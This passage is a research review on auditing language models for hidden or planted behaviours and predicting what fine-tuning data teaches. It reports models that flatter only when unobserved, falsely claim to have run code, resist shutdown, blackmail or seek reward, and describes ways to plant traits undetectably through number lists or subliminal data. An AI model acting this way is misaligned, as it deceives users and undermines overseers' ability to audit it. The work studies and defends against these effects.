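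These success rates therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and an agent more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same evidence. A success also doesn't establish that the tool explained the behaviour correctly. One group of targets is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two batch tools, which use no activations. The autoencoder's features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, so they only had to suggest a topic. The scoring compared the agent's guess with the planted behaviour and didn't test whether those features caused the model's opinions.

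### Describing activations in words

Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on that target and were among the best white-box tools overall. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives as part of its input. Researchers can train it only on activations whose content they already know, for instance because they wrote the instruction the model was following. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%, and that the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers.

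Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need known answers. It uses two models that start as copies of the target:

1. The first takes an activation h and writes a description of it.
2. The second reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
3. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the second to reduce the same error.

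The researchers score the reconstructions by the share of the activations' variance they explain, which is 1 minus the unexplained variance used with encoding probes. They first train both models on summaries written by Claude to keep the descriptions readable, and this typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can support accurate reconstruction and still contain false claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. These checks covered only claims about the text the model was reading,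 which are easier to check than claims about what the model is thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the target that Marks and colleagues had built. In the main test, the investigating agent had no access to the target's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even if the agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". The researchers trained the autoencoders for this test only on generic text, but the autoencoders started as copies of the target, so their weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents.

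When agents could search the training data, the new tool's benefit depended on which data they had. It still raised the win rate when they had data from every stage of training. When they had only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, search worked well by itself and the tool added nothing. These agents even did better than those with all the data, because the latter mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. Descriptions of activations were therefore most useful when the agent lacked the relevant data or was looking in the wrong place.

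A version of the tool trained on a later layer mentioned some of the target's individual biases but never reward models, so an investigator who picked that layer would probably have missed the target's aim. The researchers had changed the scoring rules of the earlier game to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems reasonable, but with both the scoring and the agent changed, the new win rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13% and 42%.

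### Truncating the weight change and retraining the model

Other methods start from the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, splits the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The strengths σ run from largest to smallest, and the method keeps only the first term of each matrix. If the hidden behaviour lies mostly along the strongest direction, this truncation separates the behaviour from the other effects of fine-tuning. On AuditBench, truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on demonstrations. A black-box method, which amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and those of a reference model, did as well as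 truncation.

It is unclear how well truncation would work after full fine-tuning. The behaviours in AuditBench came from rank-64 LoRA adapters, which confine the change to a small number of directions. In the full fine-tuning run that Altaf analysed, the strongest direction accounted for only about 4% of the squared strength of the update.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a model by training it a little more. They collect blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect and fine-tune the model on them while letting only a small random fraction p of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere. They calculate

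R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all the parameters)

and compare R with its value for a control model or an unrelated behaviour. If p is too small, nothing learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, everything does. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%.

One model was sycophantic only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Four others had different faults with the same trigger. Ten standard ways of drawing out hidden behaviour could not distinguish these five models from their controls. But after further training of 5% of the parameters, each model showed its fault more strongly than its control did.

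The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they were fine-tuned from. All seven had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. Other tools had added almost nothing on Llama models with this combination. The new training examples were related to the hidden behaviours but not identical to them. However, the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

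They also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. A released Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search for prompts had failed to elicit.

This is some of the best evidence that a test can detect a concealed tendency even when the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. But the investigator has to suspect the behaviour beforehand, whereas the AuditBench agent started with no hypothesis. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The company could use the method by training both its assistant and the base model on a few hundred flattering replies. If the assistant learned to flatter much sooner than the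 base model, that would suggest that fine-tuning had already moved it towards flattery, though it wouldn't reveal the mechanism.

### The same trait trained in different ways

AuditBench suggests that how a trait was trained into a model matters as much as the choice of tool. But its models may also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, and a stronger behaviour may be easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski and colleagues, controls for this by adjusting the training so that models with the same trait show it about equally often. The researchers used seven training methods to give small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food.

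They also trained "students" to imitate the finished models' answers. The table gives the share of attempts in which an investigator identified the trait from an activation oracle's answers.

| How the model got the trait | Share identified |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven direct methods | 41.1% |
| Preference training, with the trait built into the developer's original data | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
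| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given preference training | 5.6% |

Of these methods, building the trait into the developer's own data most resembles how a model might pick up a trait by accident, and it produced one of the hardest traits to find. Student models' traits may be hard to detect because the students learn from text in another model's ordinary style, which lacks the oddities of data written specially to plant a trait. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

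Otherwise, the ranking of the methods changed with the trait, the tool and the base model. Diluting the training data with unrelated text also had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the trait harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing in other text removes most of the readable traces of narrow fine-tuning. The models tested had only about a billion parameters and the traits were trivial, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

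*How to train your model organism* (2026) also recommends building realistic targets by using preference training instead of supervised fine-tuning, and by merging the trained weights partway back towards the base model. In its experiments on medical questions, several proxies for realism correlated with audit results, but the paper doesn't show that realism caused the differences.

### Behaviours nobody planted

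*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that released models already had. In one example, Gemma 3 made a mistake about a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second argument to a random whole number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

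An automated pipeline ran thousands of investigations like this and turned the results into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor built on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

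None of the tools improved the Claude model's predictions for either Gemma or a smaller Qwen model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the contrast with auditing games. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept active where nothing in the prompt calls for it, so an investigator can look for the concept that doesn't belong. The cause of Gemma's mistake was visible in the prompt, but it was hard to know that it mattered. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the true claims.

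The experiment excluded steering and activation patching because changing the activations would come close to running the test whose result the predictor had to guess. It therefore gives no evidence against those methods. It also tested only whether tools help identify which part of a prompt causes a behaviour, so a tool that failed could still help show what the model learned in training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, their tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. Karvonen and colleagues object that Claude Opus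 could guess this cause, and those in three other published case studies, from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time by suggesting where to look, but the case doesn't show that the researchers needed it to find the cause.

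## The argument for studying the training procedure instead of the trained network

Researchers eventually found a likely cause of Claude's unexpected Russian in its fine-tuning data. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people should generally explain a network by how it learns, because the trained network is too complicated to understand. They wanted to change how neuroscientists study the brain, but their evidence comes from artificial networks.

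### Short code and long weights

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The code that trains a network is short. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students routinely learn how such code works.
2. Nobody can compress the trained weights into an account that a person could grasp.
3. Understanding requires a compact account.
4. Researchers should therefore study learning rules, objectives and architecture.

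Lillicrap and Kording explain the second premise with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. They picture skill at Go as a very long list of rules in which the later ones still matter, so a player who followed any short selection from the list would play badly. They estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games (800 moves with 100 options each), so a rule that eliminated half would still leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷.

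Recognising objects is hard to compress for a similar reason. Knowing about balloons includes knowing that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that needs them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording cite evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, couldn't readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand the compressed versions.

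They support the third premise mainly from experience, writing that "at least so far" they know of no meaningful understanding without compactness. This premise is the easiest to dispute. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines, which nobody could summarise on a page, because they can find the part they need. Similarly, the company with the flattering assistant needs to understand only whatever in the network causes the flattery, not the whole network.

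Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the training procedure for now, but they don't rule out understanding trained networks. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly, and they expect good models of simple behaviours, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves.

In the same year, both of them wrote *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* with Richards and many other colleagues. The paper turns the advice into a research programme. People who build an artificial network specify an objective function (what counts as doing well), a learning rule (how the weights change) and an architecture (how the units connect), but they don't design the computations the network ends up performing. The paper proposes that neuroscientists look for the brain's versions of the same three components.

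### Starting from a base model

Data isn't among the three components, although it supplies most of the information in the weights. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this. They point out that someone could read every image and label in a dataset aloud and the listener still wouldn't grasp the whole. The training code is short partly because it leaves the data out. A full recipe for the weights θ would be

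θ = Train(code, data, seed)

and for a modern model that is anything but short. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the pretraining data for its first open-weight model at 23.8 trillion tokens.

The main reason for giving up on the trained network, that it has learned about a complicated world, applies much less to what fine-tuning adds, because the base model already exists and the new data may be small. In the reinforcement-learning example from Thinking Machines, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes), so the model can't have learned more information than that from them, even if training changed billions of weights. But "flatter the user more" is a short description only for someone who already knows what flattery is. The network's knowledge of flattery is in the base model, and nobody has a full account of it.

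Cammarata, who doubts that networks overlap many concepts in the same neurons, more recently audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds up, Lillicrap and Kording were too pessimistic about reading individual parts. But it wouldn't refute their second premise, because a list of a million clearly labelled neurons is still too long for anyone to hold in mind.

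### Knowing why and knowing what

"Understanding a network" can mean knowing why networks of this kind arise, such as why training on users' ratings tends to produce flattery, or knowing what this particular network will do. Lillicrap and Kording mostly offer the first kind of understanding. They argue that weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform, whereas a person who knows the learning rule, architecture and loss function can build variants and apply them to new problems. That is right for someone designing the next model, but a company deciding whether to release its assistant needs to know what that assistant will do.

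Knowing the training procedure would be enough if a person could work out the result from it. In practice, the only reliable way to find out what weights a procedure produces is to run it, and the resulting network still needs to be inspected or tested. OpenAI knew how it had trained its GPT-4o update but was still surprised by the model's flattery.

A fairly precise causal finding about training can still leave a lot unexplained. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and that other models lacked. Two of these, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different teacher removed the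 traits, but dropping the prompts altogether didn't. The researchers could therefore identify the teacher as a cause and act on that without knowing which examples, or which properties of them, passed the traits on.

### The same recipe with a different seed

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) is the classic experiment on how much a training procedure determines when it doesn't specify the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new output layer differed between runs.

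On ordinary test questions, the 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Few training examples penalised a model for ignoring word order, so a model that relied on shared words and one that made some use of grammar could reach nearly the same loss.

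D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification. They defined a training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found such pipelines in several fields, including medical imaging and genomics, and showed that the resulting models could behave very differently from one another when conditions changed.

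These results are old, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Fine-tuning it also required a new output layer with random starting weights, which a chat model doesn't need. A modern model might therefore vary less between seeds. This is hard to test on the largest models because repeating their training is so expensive. The reinforcement learning for Beam took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks, so running it 100 times with different seeds is impractical.

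A recent experiment on a smaller model does show some dependence on the seed. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to continue lists with random numbers between 0 and 999. For each number in the training data, they estimated whether learning to predict it would push the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then retrained the original model, leaving out of the loss the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from that answer. The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17% in the original model to 80%. When they left out numbers at random, it stayed at about 18–21%.

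Someone who read the training data would see only random numbers. Long and Paulo also report that the numbers that work best differ between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different seeds or data orders. A researcher who knew the recipe but not the seed therefore couldn't predict what a model would learn from a given selection of numbers.

The result was still fairly reproducible in the Llama model itself. The 80% is an average over five seeds, and if two of those runs had stayed at 17%, the average couldn't have been higher than 67%, so at least four of the five must have moved towards elephants.

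Training procedures with similar descriptions can differ in more than the random seed. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and misaligned behaviour in AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a test for whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about whatever produces its reward. They took checkpoints from different points in a training run and fine-tuned them on invented documents describing what the model's grader favoured and what another authority, such as the users or the law, favoured. Then they tracked which of them the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't appear.

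That replication was small, and it can't show which difference between the models mattered. But if its result is right, knowing that a model was trained with "reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers" isn't enough to predict whether it will become a reward seeker.

### Outcomes that recur

Some results of training are the same almost every time. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test questions is one, and Kendiukhov describes others from pretraining. In a study of 34 transformers, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The benefit from earlier text rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is 1.44 bits of information). The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after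 it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, an induction head predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Kendiukhov also cites work on 46 checkpoints in which attention heads specialised in syntax in much the same way across random seeds.

A training procedure can also produce regular results when two goals fit the training equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

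There is regularity within single runs too. Yuchen et al. report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the dominant part of the weight update changes linearly during reinforcement learning, which they checked on 13 language models and 10 algorithms. By extrapolating the final update from a short early stretch, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This makes it possible to predict where a run is heading once it has started, which is easier than predicting the result from the recipe alone. These results concern reasoning performance and provide little evidence about side effects.

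One way to reconcile these findings is that outcomes tend to be stable when the training signal or the architecture strongly favours them, and to vary when it doesn't. Induction heads, for example, lower the loss on almost any text, whereas BERT's treatment of word order hardly affected its loss. This is a problem for the company, which is worried about how the assistant will behave in situations the fine-tuning data never covered, where the training signal may not favour one outcome over another.

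### Studying the network as it trains

Researchers can save checkpoints and study the network while it is learning, so they don't have to choose between the training procedure and the trained network. This approach, called developmental interpretability, is the subject of Kendiukhov's review. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra argues for it by comparison with biology. An animal can have an organ that was useful only to its ancestors, and a trained network can likewise contain structure left over from an earlier phase of training. Someone who looks only at the trained network may think that structure has a function it no longer has.

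Kendiukhov describes cases where the training history matters. On some synthetic tasks, a transformer can either work out the answer from examples in its prompt or store the answer in its weights. Often it learns to use the prompt first, then switches to stored answers with longer training. The loss keeps falling throughout, so the loss curve doesn't show the switch. Small transformers trained on remainder arithmetic first memorise the answers, then gradually build a general method while retaining the memorised answers, and finally drop those answers. A researcher who examined only a checkpoint from the middle phase would find both mechanisms and couldn't tell which one would last.

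Another of his examples, closer to fine-tuning, is continued pretraining on new facts. The model first forms a rough circuit whose connections change quickly. The connections then settle, and training mostly refines the computation within them. Researchers may therefore disagree about whether fine-tuning rewires circuits partly because they looked at different stages of training.

The random-number experiment also shows why it helps to look partway through training. Long and Paulo's main estimates came from a model that had already trained on the full set of numbers, and leaving out the anti-elephant numbers based on those estimates raised the elephant rate to 50–83%. When they used the original model for the estimates, the rate rose only to about 25–28%. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that even a very short trial run was a better guide than the base model for selecting which weights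 to train.

Kendiukhov hopes that developers will eventually monitor training for the first signs of something like a "deception circuit" and intervene before the circuit is complete. They would need to know what such a circuit looks like and show at each checkpoint that the model uses it. Showing that a model uses a circuit is already difficult for a single finished network.

### Counting behaviours instead of circuits

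Another way to follow training is to measure how often a model shows a given trait, without analyzing its circuits. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a formal framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research were coauthors. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers report verifying it empirically across training pipelines and models. They wanted a quantitative account because discussion of how traits spread has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and because a developer who knows which pressure is responsible for a misaligned trait can address the cause.

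A textbook model of reinforcement learning gives an idea of what such pressures look like. (It is much simpler than a real training run.) Suppose a model has several ways of responding, where response i has logit zᵢ, probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ. If r̄ is the average reward over all responses and η is the learning rate, the expected update is

Δzᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose the company's assistant gives a clear explanation 10% of the time, flatters the customer 2% of the time, and otherwise answers badly. Customers like explanations and flattery equally, so each earns a reward of 1, while bad answers earn 0, for an average reward of 0.12. The logit for explanations rises by 0.10 × 0.88η = 0.088η, and the logit for flattery by 0.02 × 0.88η = 0.0176η. Explanations gain five times as fast, though the reward is the same, and their lead grows with every update. If the two starting percentages were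 swapped, flattery would pull ahead instead.

*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines this kind of "rich-get-richer" effect. The group is interested in how a model's alignment before heavy reinforcement learning affects the result. In a real network, responses share weights, so rewarding one changes how likely the others are, and a trait can become more common simply because it accompanies something that is rewarded.

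Toy models can also suggest less obvious effects. *Physics of RL* asks when training will favour a model that reasons about how to get reward over one that has learned behaviours that happen to earn it. In its toy model, more diverse training tasks favour the reward-seeker, presumably because its reasoning works on every task while a learned habit works only on some. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be for it to be favoured, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. For real models, this is only a hypothesis.

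Everyone can agree on how to count a trait measured from outputs, but the count can't separate models that flatter for different reasons. To separate them, a theory of selection would have to cover what happens inside the network. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with the idea that training selects among circuits but came to doubt it, because its predictions change a great deal depending on what counts as a circuit. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, prefers to talk of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence during training. He thinks a vocabulary closer to the training dynamics would improve alignment research. But identifying a cognitive pattern in a particular model would require the tools for inspecting networks that Lillicrap and Kording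 hoped to do without.

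## Predicting what a model will learn from its fine-tuning data

As a safeguard, developers can have someone look through the fine-tuning data before training and predict what the model will learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 64 small datasets. Machine learning researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

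### Guessing the side effect

In a study by the nonprofit Transluce, each dataset held about 150 prompts with responses, and fine-tuning a small Qwen model on it made at least one of eight behaviours more common. These included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. The text showed few signs of these behaviours. For example, one dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but after training on it, the model responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

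Twenty-five researchers took part, and Ye and colleagues excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 each made eight predictions. For each prediction, they saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and chose one behaviour from the list of eight. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset.

After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that most datasets induced several of the eight behaviours, and they decided to count any behaviour that a dataset induced as a correct answer. Random guessing therefore scored as high as 50%. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was right 57% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

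The stricter scores better measure how much GPT-5.6 inferred from reading the data. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time, without reading the data, would therefore have scored about 67% under the looser rule, more than the human experts did. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on almost any of these datasets made the small model more likely to answer questions about shutdown instead of giving disclaimers. But a constant answer can't explain GPT-5.6's score of 57% under the strict rule, so it did find clues that people missed.

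### What the result means for ordinary data

Ye and colleagues chose these datasets by searching for data that looked natural and whose effects language models failed to predict, then picking 64 examples that varied in how surprising they were. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the least surprising examples and only 5 points above chance on the most surprising. The headline figure of 63% depends on this mix, so it doesn't estimate how often an expert would be right about an ordinary dataset.

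Many effects of ordinary data are easy to foresee. If the company with the flattering assistant finds that its customer conversations are full of flattery, it should expect a flattering model. In another way, its task is harder than the one in the study, because it would not have a list of eight possible side effects. Ye and colleagues also ran an open-ended version, in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four guesses for each of the 6,575 datasets in their full collection. For 19% of the datasets, none of the guesses matched the intended behaviour.

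The size of the collection shows that innocent-looking data with odd effects is easy to find for someone who searches for it. The study doesn't show how often developers produce such data by accident, but it does happen. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered only after deployment.

A prediction from the data alone is possible only if the data has roughly the same effect on different models. Ye and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning five other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on every dataset. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became more common in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect the automated readers had predicted and 53% for those they had all missed. Some effects also failed to reappear when the researchers fine-tuned the original model again. The most surprising effects are therefore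 also the least stable, and some failures to predict them probably reflect noise in the effects themselves.

Training may make language models better at predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Two days after the study came out, Transluce's *Research* page listed a companion project, *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, among its projects on training specialised models to answer questions about how other models behave.

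### Twenty-four traits and their effects on one another

Another way to measure foresight is to train a model towards one trait and ask forecasters what happens to the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this with 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and caring about animals. For each trait they fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers that displayed it, then measured all 24 traits. They call the result spillover:

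S(A→B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

The scores are log-odds, scaled by how much they vary for each trait. Some of the spillover is hard to anticipate. Training on cooperation raised all three models' willingness to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation score by 1.10.

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting spillover. They scored each by the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

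| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show trait A | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecast | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that targets no trait | 0.34 |
| How the traits correlate in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast about itself | 0.24 |
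| The effect in reverse, of B on A | 0.18 |

The forecasts that did best all required running an experiment. Claude had only the definitions of the traits, the test questions and the scoring rules, and it did about as well as a forecast that copied the effects of training on data not aimed at any trait. Even the average effect of training on other traits, which ignores what trait A is, predicted much better than Claude did. Models evidently change in characteristic ways whatever they are trained on. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift pointed back towards the base model behind the chat version, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits, so fine-tuning on almost anything seems to undo some of the earlier chat training.

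The team also invited outsiders to submit forecasts before it released the data. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026), written by a member of the team, reports the results. Entrants could upload numbers or write a theory of how spillover works, which Claude turned into numbers. The best theory, that spillover follows the correlations between traits in people, scored 0.30 out of a possible 0.85. An outside entry called Quine left 672 cells of its forecast blank. It scored 0.36 and came first when the blanks were ignored, but scored 0.28 and came fifth when each blank counted as a prediction of no change.

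Hunter and colleagues ran each fine-tuning once, so some of the results nobody predicted may be due to chance. But results from other models reached 0.71. Much of the pattern is therefore reproducible, and the theories missed most of it. The source of the pattern is less clear. An answer written to show cooperation also has a tone, a length and an attitude to the user, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these details from spillover between traits.

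### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, a careful enough reader might have found some clue in the text, but *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), describes a phenomenon in which the text has no clue that a reader could find. The researchers had a "teacher" model that prefers owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way.

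This works only under certain conditions. The main one is that the teacher and the student must start from the same weights. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher's training has moved it to θ₀ + t. If t is small, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about Jt, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each weight. Now let the student take one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

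s = ηJᵀJt

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the dot product of the two changes:

s·t = ηtᵀJᵀJt = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whether the inputs are about owls or numbers. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

The calculation can't be the whole explanation, though. It assumes plain gradient descent, and subliminal learning seems to need an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a preference for answering in German passed between copies of Gemma with an adaptive optimiser but never with plain gradient descent. Their teacher also had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so t was zero.

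Subliminal learning makes it harder to clean a dataset by deleting the bad examples. Engels and Nanda list it among seven possible reasons why such filtering often failed to remove unwanted traits from Gemini. In *GhostBusters* (2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write that having a language model judge the training documents can work well if the documents obviously display the behaviour. Judging them is much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the whole dataset, as it can be when a developer trains one model on another's answers. They cite work in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to the other this way.

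For the company, this means the origin of its training data can matter as much as the content. Suppose an earlier version of its assistant, which flattered people, wrote some of the example replies. If both versions come from the same base model, the new one might inherit the flattery even from replies about router settings that contain no praise. Replies from an unrelated model wouldn't carry that risk, though they could still pass on a trait through wording or tone.

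### The same examples in different company

Clarke and colleagues' main result is about mixing such data with other data. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers, with each request coming from a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that were plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on them. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, whoever was asking.

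Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. Although these lists had no connection with German, the model fine-tuned on the mixture answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't. The extra training steps don't explain this, because training on the original 5,000 lists for just as long still produced no German. When they held the total at 30,000 lists, German answers were most common (58.7%) when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking teacher, and disappeared when all of them did.

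They attribute this to ambiguity in the first dataset. In every example, a hidden signal for German appears with both a request for numbers and the name Michael, so the model can learn to associate the signal with either. The request is a much larger part of the prompt, so associating the signal with it takes a smaller change. That association has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The added lists show number requests without the signal, so only the name predicts it.

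A simple regression model makes this precise. If n_p is the number of examples with the hidden signal and n_c the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that shows up in conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and c is much larger. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 examples that carry the signal and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. Consistent with this, the experiment produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

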